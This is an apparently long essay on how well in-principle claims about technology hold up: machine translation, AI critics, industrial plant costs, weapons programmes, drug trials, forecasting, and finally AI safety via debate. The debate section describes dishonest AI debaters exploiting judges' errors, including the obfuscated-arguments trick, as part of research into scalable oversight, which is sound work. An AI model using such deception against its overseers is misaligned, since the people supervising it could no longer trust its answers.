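In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person working more than half-time on machine translation. By the end of 1958 the equivalent of more than 200 people were working on it full-time, and he had concluded that their main goal was impossible. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) uses an example from a child's story, in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen."

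Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out that the pen in "The box was in the pen" is a playpen. Readers can do so because they know that a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen, a fact that neither the grammar nor the neighbouring words supply. When colleagues asked why they couldn't give the machine the knowledge it needed, he answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Even that would not be enough, because people know endlessly many facts by inference. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on.

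Bar-Hillel was right that translation depends on knowledge of the world, and right about the programs of his day. He also warned against assuming that a program that had done most of the job was nearly finished, which he called the "80% fallacy". A program might cut the possible renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, but the remaining choices are the hard ones. His advice to have a person correct the machine's output remained good for decades.

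Bar-Hillel mistakenly assumed that somebody would have to write the encyclopedia and the rules of inference. Language models pick up much of this knowledge from the text they train on, and they handle his sentence easily. In the longer survey to which he attached the argument, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he doubted that any machine would consistently translate well unless it could learn. But he also thought his colleagues overrated statistics, which later machines learned from, and he never connected statistics with learning. Bar-Hillel (1962) still predicted that automatic translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified human translators.

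### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 the British Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months on his survey, which appeared with several replies in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). Because of the survey, AI lost much of its support in Britain for almost a decade.

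Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of disappointment. If each chess position has about 30 legal moves, there are 30^*d* possible sequences of *d* moves, which is 27,000 for three moves and about 590 trillion for ten. A computer a thousand times faster can search only about two moves further. Programs avoided this problem only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the subject, such as how to judge a chess position. Lighthill concluded that the intelligence in these programs was human and that general-purpose programs were as remote as ever.

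John McCarthy, the Dartmouth proposal's lead author, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The proposal does call trying every possible answer inefficient. But in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy conceded much of the case against the General Problem Solver (GPS). Its inventors had believed that any problem could fit their scheme and had published predictions based on that belief, and "regrettably they were mistaken". McCarthy also wrongly thought that master-level chess would require more than better search, probably including a way to represent patterns of play.

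In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching an enormous number of positions, which it scored with an evaluation function that people had designed. Its special hardware searched fast enough to win at chess despite the combinatorial explosion of possible moves, but this approach would have been hopeless for ordinary conversation.

The combinatorial explosion Lighthill described was therefore a sound objection to unguided search and to general programs built on it, but a poor guide to the limits of machines, because learning can supply the guidance. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to judge chess positions by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Lighthill had also written that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and neural networks were reading handwritten cheques in the 1990s.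 But he also reported a forecast that proved correct. The general view among those who had studied the work was that highly general learning systems with a large store of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and Lighthill refused to speculate beyond it.

### Dreyfus and the digital computer

Dreyfus had made a deeper objection eight years earlier. He argued that everyday situations contain no fixed list of relevant facts. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checks every possibility never finishes, and one that excludes some in advance will sometimes miss the fact that matters. People do neither, since facts they are barely aware of influence what they notice. Dreyfus made similar arguments about the meanings of words,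 which depend on a context made up of other words, and about deciding which features of a problem are essential.

He concluded that digital computers could make progress on simple formal tasks such as logic, but that natural language, unstructured problems and distorted patterns needed computers "of an entirely different sort".

The first part of Dreyfus's argument was a very good diagnosis. Programmers spent decades trying to write down common sense and kept running into the problems he described. But he treated a limit on explicit rules as a limit on digital machines. In a neural network on an ordinary computer, each word of the input slightly changes thousands of numbers at once, and together they determine the answer. The network doesn't go through a list of facts one by one, and the process is somewhat like the background awareness that Dreyfus thought only people had. Although the arithmetic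 is discrete and exact, nobody has to state the relevant facts that way.

Dreyfus even quoted a description of the alternative from Shannon, who had suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer whose individual parts have no simple, easily described function. That description fits neural networks well, though engineers ended up simulating them on conventional hardware.

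Seymour Papert attacked Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an essay republished by Daily Papert. He objected that failing to imagine how an algorithm could work is no reason to think none exists. The objection was fair, and it applies equally to the judgment about extra layers that he and Minsky published soon afterwards.

### What worked

The missing piece was backpropagation, a way to train hidden units. If each unit responds smoothly instead of switching abruptly, calculus can show how the network's total error *E* would change with any weight *w* in any layer. Training then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

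*w* ← *w* − η ∂*E*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. Paul Werbos proposed using this method for neural networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. It lets a network develop its own features. Two researchers whom Dreyfus quoted had described this as the most important kind of learning and said that no program could do it. Backpropagation has no guarantee comparable to the perceptron convergence theorem and can settle on poor weights. Researchers adopted it because it worked in practice, and it worked better as they added data and computing power. In 2012 a network trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Developers later trained much larger networks to predict text, and found that a single model could translate, write programs and answer questions.

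In April 2020 Conversable Economist could still reasonably write that a "considerable distance" remained to the future Simon had described. Much of that gap has since closed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous conjecture about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. McCarthy had thought in the 1970s that driving a car in an uncontrolled environment was well beyond the techniques of the time. By mid-November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), though California had just barred them from freeways after several drove into an area closed for construction.

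AI is still weak at some kinds of judgment. That November, Sarah Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to pick which of two AI safety proposals experts preferred, and it did worse than chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Kind | Score at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can simulate every feature of intelligence | Class | Right for a very wide range, "every" still open |
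| GPS can be extended to problems in general | Design | Wrong |
| A single-layer perceptron can learn any separable task | Design | Right, but too few tasks are separable |
| Some network with several layers can learn language and vision | Class | Right |
| A computer will be chess champion by 1967 | Date | 30 years late |
| A computer will prove an important new theorem by 1967 | Date | At least 29 years late |
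| Critics will admire a computer's music by 1967 | Date | Unclear, since critics disagree |
| Most psychological theories will be programs by 1967 | Date | Wrong |
| No highly general learning system before 2001 | Date | Right |

The figure for theorems is based on 1996, when a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an old question in algebra. It would be higher if that result were considered too minor to count. In an exchange published as Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He was right about the direction of progress in at least two cases, but chess took four times as long as he had allowed.

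The Dartmouth conjecture is harder to score than it looks because of its wording. The Dartmouth proposal anticipated that people would describe a feature of intelligence precisely and then build a machine from the description. The weights of a trained network are in a sense a precise description, but no person wrote them and nobody fully understands them. The conjecture was therefore largely right about what machines could do but probably wrong about how people would build them.

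The premise about hardware was also wrong, at least for the method that worked. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. An IBM 704, among the fastest computers available in 1955, could do about 12,000 a second, so the same training would have taken it about 800 billion years.

Smaller neural networks might have come much sooner, but a computer engineer argues in the comments on *The Perceptron Controversy* that early hardware for them would have been too expensive. A network uses every weight for every answer, while a conventional program reuses a few small circuits. Another commenter replies that a backgammon program of the 1990s took only about 2 × 10¹³ operations to train. Special hardware using 1960s magnetic memory might have performed 10⁸ operations a second, enough to train the program in a little over two days. Nobody tested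 this at the time because the training method was not yet widely known.

Neural networks therefore looked refuted from about 1969 until the mid-1980s. Many researchers wrote them off again between the mid-1990s and 2012, when other learning methods often did as well and were easier to use. In 1975, the evidence against neural networks included a correct theorem, a disappointing machine and the opinion of leading experts, but the theorem covered only networks with one layer and the machine was far too small.

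## Success rates in large samples: plants, drugs and forecasts

Samples of industrial plants, weapons, drugs and forecasts include many of the failures that famous cases tend to leave out. Researchers can also use them to test an old complaint about designs that exist only on paper.

In a memo dated 5 June 1953, Admiral Rickover, the US Navy's reactor chief, complained about the difference between academic and practical reactors. He wrote that an academic reactor is nearly always simple, small, cheap, light, quick to build and suitable for many purposes. It needs very little development because it will use mostly off-the-shelf parts, and nobody is building it yet. A practical reactor is under construction and behind schedule. It is large, heavy, complicated and very expensive, and its engineers spend an immense amount of effort on apparently trivial items, especially corrosion.

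Rickover blamed this on academic designers not having to face consequences. He said that someone working on paper can erase a mistake, dismiss practical shortcomings as "mere technical details", and find more time to give talks. Rickover offered no figures, and he was hardly neutral, since he built practical reactors himself. If he was right, early cost estimates should be too low, finished machines should do less than their designers expected, and much of the trouble should come from details that the early design left out.

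### Forty-four industrial plants

In the late 1970s the US Department of Energy wanted to know how far it could trust the estimates for plants that would make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale. Companies had built very few of these, so Merrow, Phillips and Myers of RAND collected data on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada for *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981). Most used some technology that was new at commercial scale. The plants' data came from 34 companies, which confidentially provided about 400 items of information on each plant. The companies made the final choice of plants, but the researchers asked them not to pick one just because its costs or output had been far from what they expected.

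Merrow and colleagues first compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with the plants' actual costs. They adjusted for inflation and for later decisions to change a plant's capacity or products, and they removed the cost of events that no estimator could have foreseen, such as strikes and new regulations.

| Stage of the estimate | Error that estimators usually allowed for | Average estimate, as a share of actual cost |
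|---|---|---|
| Earliest, during research | ±40% | 49% |
| Early | ±30% | 62% |
| Middle | ±20% | 78% |
| Late | ±10% | 83% |
| Latest, with detailed engineering complete | ±5% | 93% |

On average, the earliest estimates were about half the final cost. People in the industry often blamed inflation, regulation and bad luck, but all the external causes together accounted for only about a quarter of the average underestimate. The industry's estimates were probably worse overall than the table shows. Managers sometimes rejected an estimate as too high and sent it back to be reduced. Merrow and colleagues left out these reduced estimates, which were usually even further below the true cost.

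Estimates were worst when a plant relied heavily on unproven technology or when nobody had yet studied a real site. For each additional 10 percent of the investment that went into unproven steps, the estimate covered about three percentage points less of the actual cost. Costs also tended to exceed estimates by more when developers had struggled with corrosion or with impurities building up in the process, which is consistent with Rickover's remark about corrosion.

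### What the plants produced

Companies usually assumed that a new plant would produce 85–95% of its design capacity. Merrow and colleagues measured average output from the seventh to the twelfth month after start-up, when ordinary start-up problems should have been over. The 43 plants with usable data averaged 72% of design capacity. Of these, 22 fell short of 85%, and nearly a quarter produced less than 50%. Companies later permanently lowered their expectations for many of the worst plants, and most reported losing money on them.

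Four facts about a plant accounted for about 90% of the variation in output:

Output = 85.77 − 9.69*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.12*W* − 17.91*S*

Output is a percentage of design capacity. *N* is the number of steps that use commercially unproven technology. *B* is the percentage of heat and material balance equations that engineers based on data from earlier plants instead of theory. These equations describe the energy and materials flowing through each step. *W* is how much trouble the developers had with waste, on a scale from 0 to 5. *S* is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 if it handles liquids or gases.

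Suppose a company designs a plant to turn coal into liquid fuel, using four unproven steps. In other respects the plant is typical of the solids plants in the sample, with *B* at 26 and *W* at 2.4. The equation gives

85.77 − (9.69 × 4) + (0.33 × 26) − (4.12 × 2.4) − 17.91 ≈ 28

so the plant would produce only about 28% of its design capacity. If the company used just one unproven step and copied the other three from existing plants, output would rise to 57%, and probably higher, because the engineers would also have more data for the balances.

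Low output can ruin a project even when the chemistry works. Merrow and colleagues calculated that a $1.6 billion oil-shale plant running at 85% of capacity could earn a 15% return by selling its oil for less than $40 a barrel. At 50% of capacity, it would have to charge more than $60 for the same return. A shortfall in output can therefore make the use claim fail without affecting the class claim.

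The total number of steps made no difference to output once the equation included the number of new ones. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of capacity, and the others averaged 66%. Merrow and colleagues were somewhat surprised that linking proven steps in a new way didn't measurably reduce output either. The number of unproven steps is therefore the most important thing to consider when estimating whether a complicated design will work. A long design made of familiar steps may be more likely to work than a short one with several new steps.

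The term for the balances is the most relevant to in-principle arguments, because it compares theory with measurement. A plant is certain to conserve energy and mass, but engineers also need to know how the materials will behave in each step. According to the equation, a plant with balances calculated entirely from theory would produce 33 percentage points less than an otherwise identical plant with balances based entirely on data. Part of this gap may instead be due to where in the process the new equipment is, because if the first step is unfamiliar, engineers have to guess what will flow into all the later ones.

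The equation would probably be less accurate for other plants, because Merrow and colleagues chose its four variables from a much longer list using the same 43 plants on which they reported its accuracy. It also gives implausible answers at the extremes, such as 119% for a liquids plant with no new steps, complete data and no waste problems. The researchers warned readers about using the exact coefficients to make predictions, but the direction of the effects seems much more reliable.

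Companies were slow to learn from these results. Neither cost estimates nor output improved over the roughly 12 years the sample covers. Merrow and colleagues suggested that many companies kept poor records and tended to treat each failure as a one-off. Some companies protected themselves by demanding an expected return of 25–40% a year before building a plant with unproven technology.

Every plant in the sample had started up, so the figures show how well a first plant works once a company is confident enough to build it. They exclude designs that companies abandoned earlier, and so can't show how likely a new class of process is to get that far. In a previous RAND study of ten pioneering energy plants, companies had built only four, and three of those performed poorly. A first plant's poor performance is also weak evidence against its class. Merrow and colleagues expected later plants of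 the same kind to do markedly better, provided that engineers learned from the first one and didn't add more new features.

### Weapons programmes that started early

The US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) assessed 62 weapons programmes with a total cost of more than $950 billion. Only 16% of the programmes began development after all their critical technologies had been shown to work in a realistic environment.

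| Change from the first full estimate | Began with mature technology | Began with immature technology |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost, weighted by programme size | +2.6% | +32.3% |
| Development cost, simple average | +7% | +56% |
| Cost per weapon, weighted by programme size | less than +1% | +30% |
| Cost per weapon, simple average | +21% | +31% |
| Schedule | less than 1 month late | more than 20 months late |

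The weighted figures, which GAO used in its main findings, give expensive programmes more influence. With simple averages, mature technology still makes a very large difference to development costs but a much smaller one to the cost of each weapon. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) reported nearly the same gap in development costs a year earlier, 34.9% against 4.8%. This only weakly confirms the finding, because many of the same programmes appear in both years.

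Starting with mature technology may not explain the whole gap. The mature group contained at most about ten programmes, and they may have been attempting less. Many of the 62 programmes were also unfinished, so their costs could still rise. But programmes with more mature technology did have lower cost growth. Development costs grew by 2.6% for programmes that met GAO's test of maturity and 32.3% for those that didn't. Growth was about 8.4% for programmes that met the Defense Department's slightly weaker test, which allowed a less realistic environment.

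A machine built with mature technologies can still be unreliable. The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, an amphibious armoured vehicle for the US Marines, had mature technologies and a stable design, but reliability failures in testing forced its managers to delay production and change the design. Officials' ratings of maturity can also be misleading. In a separate group of eight programmes, six declared their technologies mature but later had significant delays and overruns.

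When costs rise, the armed forces often buy fewer weapons. One missile-warning system was originally planned as five satellites for $4.2 billion, but by 2007 the plan was three satellites for $10.4 billion. Even if the satellites worked perfectly, they might provide much less than the government originally expected.

Weapon programmes still often start before their technologies are mature. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined a faster route that the Defense Department created for programmes it hoped to complete within five years. Of the 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies. GAO recommended that the department require mature technologies at the start or develop the immature ones separately, and the department agreed.

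These programmes already had official approval and large budgets, and many were improving familiar kinds of weapon. The audits therefore measure the cost of committing to a design too soon, not the probability that an untested technology will eventually work.

### Drugs that ought to work

Most new drugs begin with an argument that some mechanism should treat a disease. For example, if a protein helps cause the disease, a molecule that blocks the protein should help patients. Companies have tested thousands of these arguments in the same sequence of trials. Phase I trials mainly test safety in a small group of people, phase II trials test for a benefit in patients, and phase III trials test whether the benefit holds in larger groups. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug.

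The trade association BIO and two data companies calculated how often drug programmes passed each stage between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | Share that moved on |
|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% |
| Phase II | 29% |
| Phase III | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 91% |

Multiplying the four figures gives an overall success rate of about 8%. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) use a similar figure of about 10% in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*.

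Phase II trials have the lowest success rate and are usually the first serious test of whether a drug's mechanism works in patients. Every drug that enters human trials has already worked in some laboratory model of the disease, according to *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome*, but 51% of phase II trials between 2005 and 2015 missed their main objective. A laboratory model can leave out whatever makes the human disease hard to treat, much as the small pedrail that impressed Churchill did not show how heavy the full-sized one would be.

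The 90% failure rate for drug programmes measures how often design claims fail, because each programme tests a particular drug. The class claim, that *some* drug using the mechanism can treat the disease, is probably right more often. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* attributes about half of drug failures to lack of efficacy and about a quarter to lack of safety. A toxic molecule can fail even if its mechanism is sound, and another molecule with the same mechanism may later succeed.

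### Evidence from human genes

Researchers can use genetics to check a drug's proposed mechanism before the first trial. Some people inherit a variant that weakens a gene, and their health gives a rough idea of what would happen if a drug blocked that gene's protein. For example, people with variants that disable the gene PCSK9 have unusually low cholesterol and less heart disease. Companies later developed drugs that block the PCSK9 protein, and these drugs also lower cholesterol. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls this success an outlier, so a large sample is needed to show whether genetic evidence usually helps.

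Minikel and colleagues compared programmes that had genetic evidence for their mechanism with programmes that had none:

relative success = (success rate with genetic support) ÷ (success rate without it)

Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. If 10% of all programmes had genetic support and 10% of all programmes succeeded, the success rate would be about 22% with support and 9% without. Genetic support would be very useful to a company choosing between two drugs, but more than three-quarters of the supported drugs would still fail.

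The ratio was higher when researchers were more confident that they had identified the right gene, but the size of the gene's effect on the disease made little difference. This is reasonable because a drug can change a protein's activity much more than a common genetic variant does. A small genetic effect can still show that the protein helps cause the disease, which is the premise the drug depends on.

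Researchers made most of these comparisons after they knew which drugs had succeeded. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, also tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes, and found that evidence from single-gene diseases did. But genetic evidence was not used to choose the programmes in the early studies, so according to the *Mendelian randomization* review, it is unclear how much a company would gain by using it to pick drugs.

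Two other figures about approved drugs can be mistaken for success rates. About 60% of the drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had genetic support, but this figure omits every drug that failed, so it doesn't show how often supported drugs succeed. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* applies Minikel and colleagues' method to 37,377 pairings of a drug target with a disease, excluding cancers. About 12% of the pairings had reached approval, but some of the others may still be in trials.

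A 10% success rate would be far too pessimistic for Clarke's satellites, because their orbits followed from well-tested laws. Nobody can yet calculate what a new molecule will do in the human body. The drug figures are a better guide to designs that rely on a simplified model of something poorly understood, although even for those designs 10% is only a rough estimate.

### Forecasts of what would arrive

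In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright judged that about 80% of their forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti checked forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high, but forecasts about collecting and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects.

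Albright's explanation was that computers and communications were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967. A forecaster can extend such a trend without knowing which design will continue it. These lists are therefore better evidence about class claims in fields that are already advancing than about a class with no working example.

Reviews of famous futurists have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because the reviewers graded predictions differently. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He concluded in 2022 that futurists' record seemed fine. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed futurists the same year, including Ray Kurzweil, and recalls in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions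 been?* that he found both their predictions and their reasoning generally wrong. He also thought Arb's grading was too generous.

The dispute is hard to settle because many of the predictions were vague and the two reviews covered different people. A lenient grader gives credit if anything resembling the prediction exists, while a strict one also requires the right details and date. Graders would disagree in the same way about the Lexington Report's "some version of nuclear-powered flight".

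Pessimists can forecast badly too. Luu graded the predictions of Ed Zitron, a prominent AI sceptic who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025. Luu reasonably argues that people are probably wrong to call something impossible if it is already happening, but this rule doesn't help with a technology that nobody has demonstrated.

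### The underestimation of AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. The general public underestimated it most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most people, but several of his own forecasts were still much too low.

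| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
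| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their forecast was nearly three decades too late. Herbert Simon had made the opposite error in 1957, when he expected an important new theorem within ten years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

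Some forecasts, though, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, graded a scenario of very rapid AI progress from their own organisation. They found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on total economic output or employment.

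Todd's misses are less independent than they look. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so many of his forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters did the same, their errors may largely reflect the same mistake about that trend. Todd also graded his own forecasts, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did theirs, although test scores and revenue are harder to grade generously than the predictions in a futurist's essay.

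All these questions concerned already working systems that companies were spending heavily to improve. Forecasters could have done well by extending the recent trend, as Kahn and Wiener did with computers. An unbuilt architecture has no trend to extend, so past underestimates of AI as a whole are little reason to expect any particular untested design to work.

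## Alignment by debate and by verified world models

An architecture that nobody has built has no track record, so supporters of two well-known plans for safe AI rely on mathematics instead. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and training rewards the winner. In the plan based on verified world models, an AI system may not act until a computer has checked a proof that its actions are safe. Theorems about debate already exist, but the second plan would need a new proof for each system. For both plans, the hard question is how closely the assumptions match real judges, real AI systems and the world.

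### The debate game

Developers often train AI systems by asking people to rate their answers. This fails once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one, as might happen with a long contract or a large program. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving the judge help from a second AI system, which gains by exposing the first one's mistakes. The game has four steps:

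1. Two AI systems receive a question and each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things.
4. Training adjusts each system to win more often.

Once training is over, people can use the opening answers without running the debates.

Suppose two AI systems debate where a judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to know about passports beforehand, and the debate followed a single line of argument instead of covering every consideration. Irving and colleagues hope that well-trained systems would open with the best answer, since a good opponent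 would defeat anything worse.

The hope in "AI safety via debate" depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper presents this claim as a question for experiments.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of *memory*, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse its memory, it may run for an exponential number of steps, so PSPACE includes some questions that seem impractically slow to answer directly.

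Let *H* be the judge's program and *q* the question. With no help, the judge can answer only what *H*(*q*) can work out. If one system supplies evidence *x*, the judge can also answer questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. With an opponent who replies *y*, the first system wins if there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) favours it for *every* *y*. More turns give a longer chain:

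there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ … such that *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

Mathematicians already knew that every PSPACE question can be put in this form with a polynomial number of turns, so for each one, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a big question. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are seven. Each turn, she must split her count between the two halves of the range, and her opponent, Bob, challenges one half.

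| Range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob. Alice could have divided her count differently, but two correct counts cannot add up to a false total, so at least one would still have been false, and Bob could have challenged it. If she had told the truth, he would have had no false count to challenge. The judge did four additions and checked one number. With numbers of up to 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ candidates, but the debate takes only 100 rounds.

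### What the theorem assumes

Bob won because he knew the true count in every range. For numbers of 400 binary digits, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2²⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could finish. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a study of how to check a single AI system without an opponent, also points this out. The theorem gives the rules of a game but no way to train debaters to play it perfectly. Irving and colleagues described such results as "analogies only". They had some reason for optimism about training, because programs that practised against themselves could already play Go better than any human.

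The judge also has to be reliable. *H* never makes a mistake, but people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Irving and colleagues thought debate would work above some level of judging ability, but didn't know whether people reach it. If people are below that level, better debaters could make the results worse, because they would be better at exploiting the judge's errors.

Debate also requires honesty to be the winning strategy. In the prime-counting game the rules guarantee this, because every lie leads to a number that the judge can check. Many questions that people care about have no such final check, and a misleading argument might sound better than an honest one. The central claim is therefore an extra assumption about people that the theorem doesn't prove.

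### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of real computers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates this with an example about prime numbers, following a 2020 article by Beth Barnes. Suppose *x* is the product of two huge primes, like the numbers in Cocks's encryption method, and Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of *x* into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

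Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows that Alice is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But to win he has to pick the range that contains the factor, which is about as hard as breaking the encryption. If he guesses, he loses 999 times out of 1,000. Alice doesn't need to know where the factor is either. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. In this example Bob could show the judge the quick test, but other questions may have no such shortcut.

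One answer, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to limit debate to questions that a step-by-step procedure could settle, with a human judgement at some of the steps. One system writes out the steps, the other points to a wrong one, and a person checks only what is in dispute. The theorems guarantee that the honest system needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem, and that the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the procedure is. For example, a person might read only a few sentences of a legal contract, whether it has ten pages or a thousand. Some of the results allow for human judgements that vary at random, and the researchers checked the main theorem for that case with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

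This rules out Alice's trick, because nobody can try every possible factor of a huge number. It also rules out any question that nobody has a workable procedure for answering, which may include many of the questions people most need help with.

In prover–estimator debate, proposed in 2025, Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the false one. He can give each of Alice's 1,000 claims a 99.9% probability of being true. He then expects one false claim, which fits his view that *x* has a factor somewhere. Alice must then choose a claim and show that his estimate for it is too high or too low. She can't, because she doesn't know where the factor is either, so a flaw that nobody can find no longer helps a dishonest debater.

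The guarantee holds only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. If a conclusion needs 1,000 independent claims all to be true, a doubt of 0.1% about each leaves only a 37% chance that it holds. An honest Alice could lose with an argument like that, so she has to find a more stable one, and nobody knows how often one exists. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a newer theoretical paper, describes prover–estimator debate as progress on the problem, which seems accurate.

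### Trials with people and with models

Irving and colleagues' first experiment involved no people. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few bright pixels. Two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

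The conditions suited debate unusually well. The programs could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them, and they tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so they played close to perfectly. The dishonest program also had to name its digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest program won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

Later experiments with people and language models often gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. In Michael and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a hidden story. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges scored 88% with debates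 between AI models and 60% without help.

Some debate experiments give the debaters a text that the judge can't see, as a substitute for superior intelligence. This is convenient but a poor substitute, because a debater can quote the text to prove a point, while a system that reasons better than its judge may have no such simple evidence to show. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

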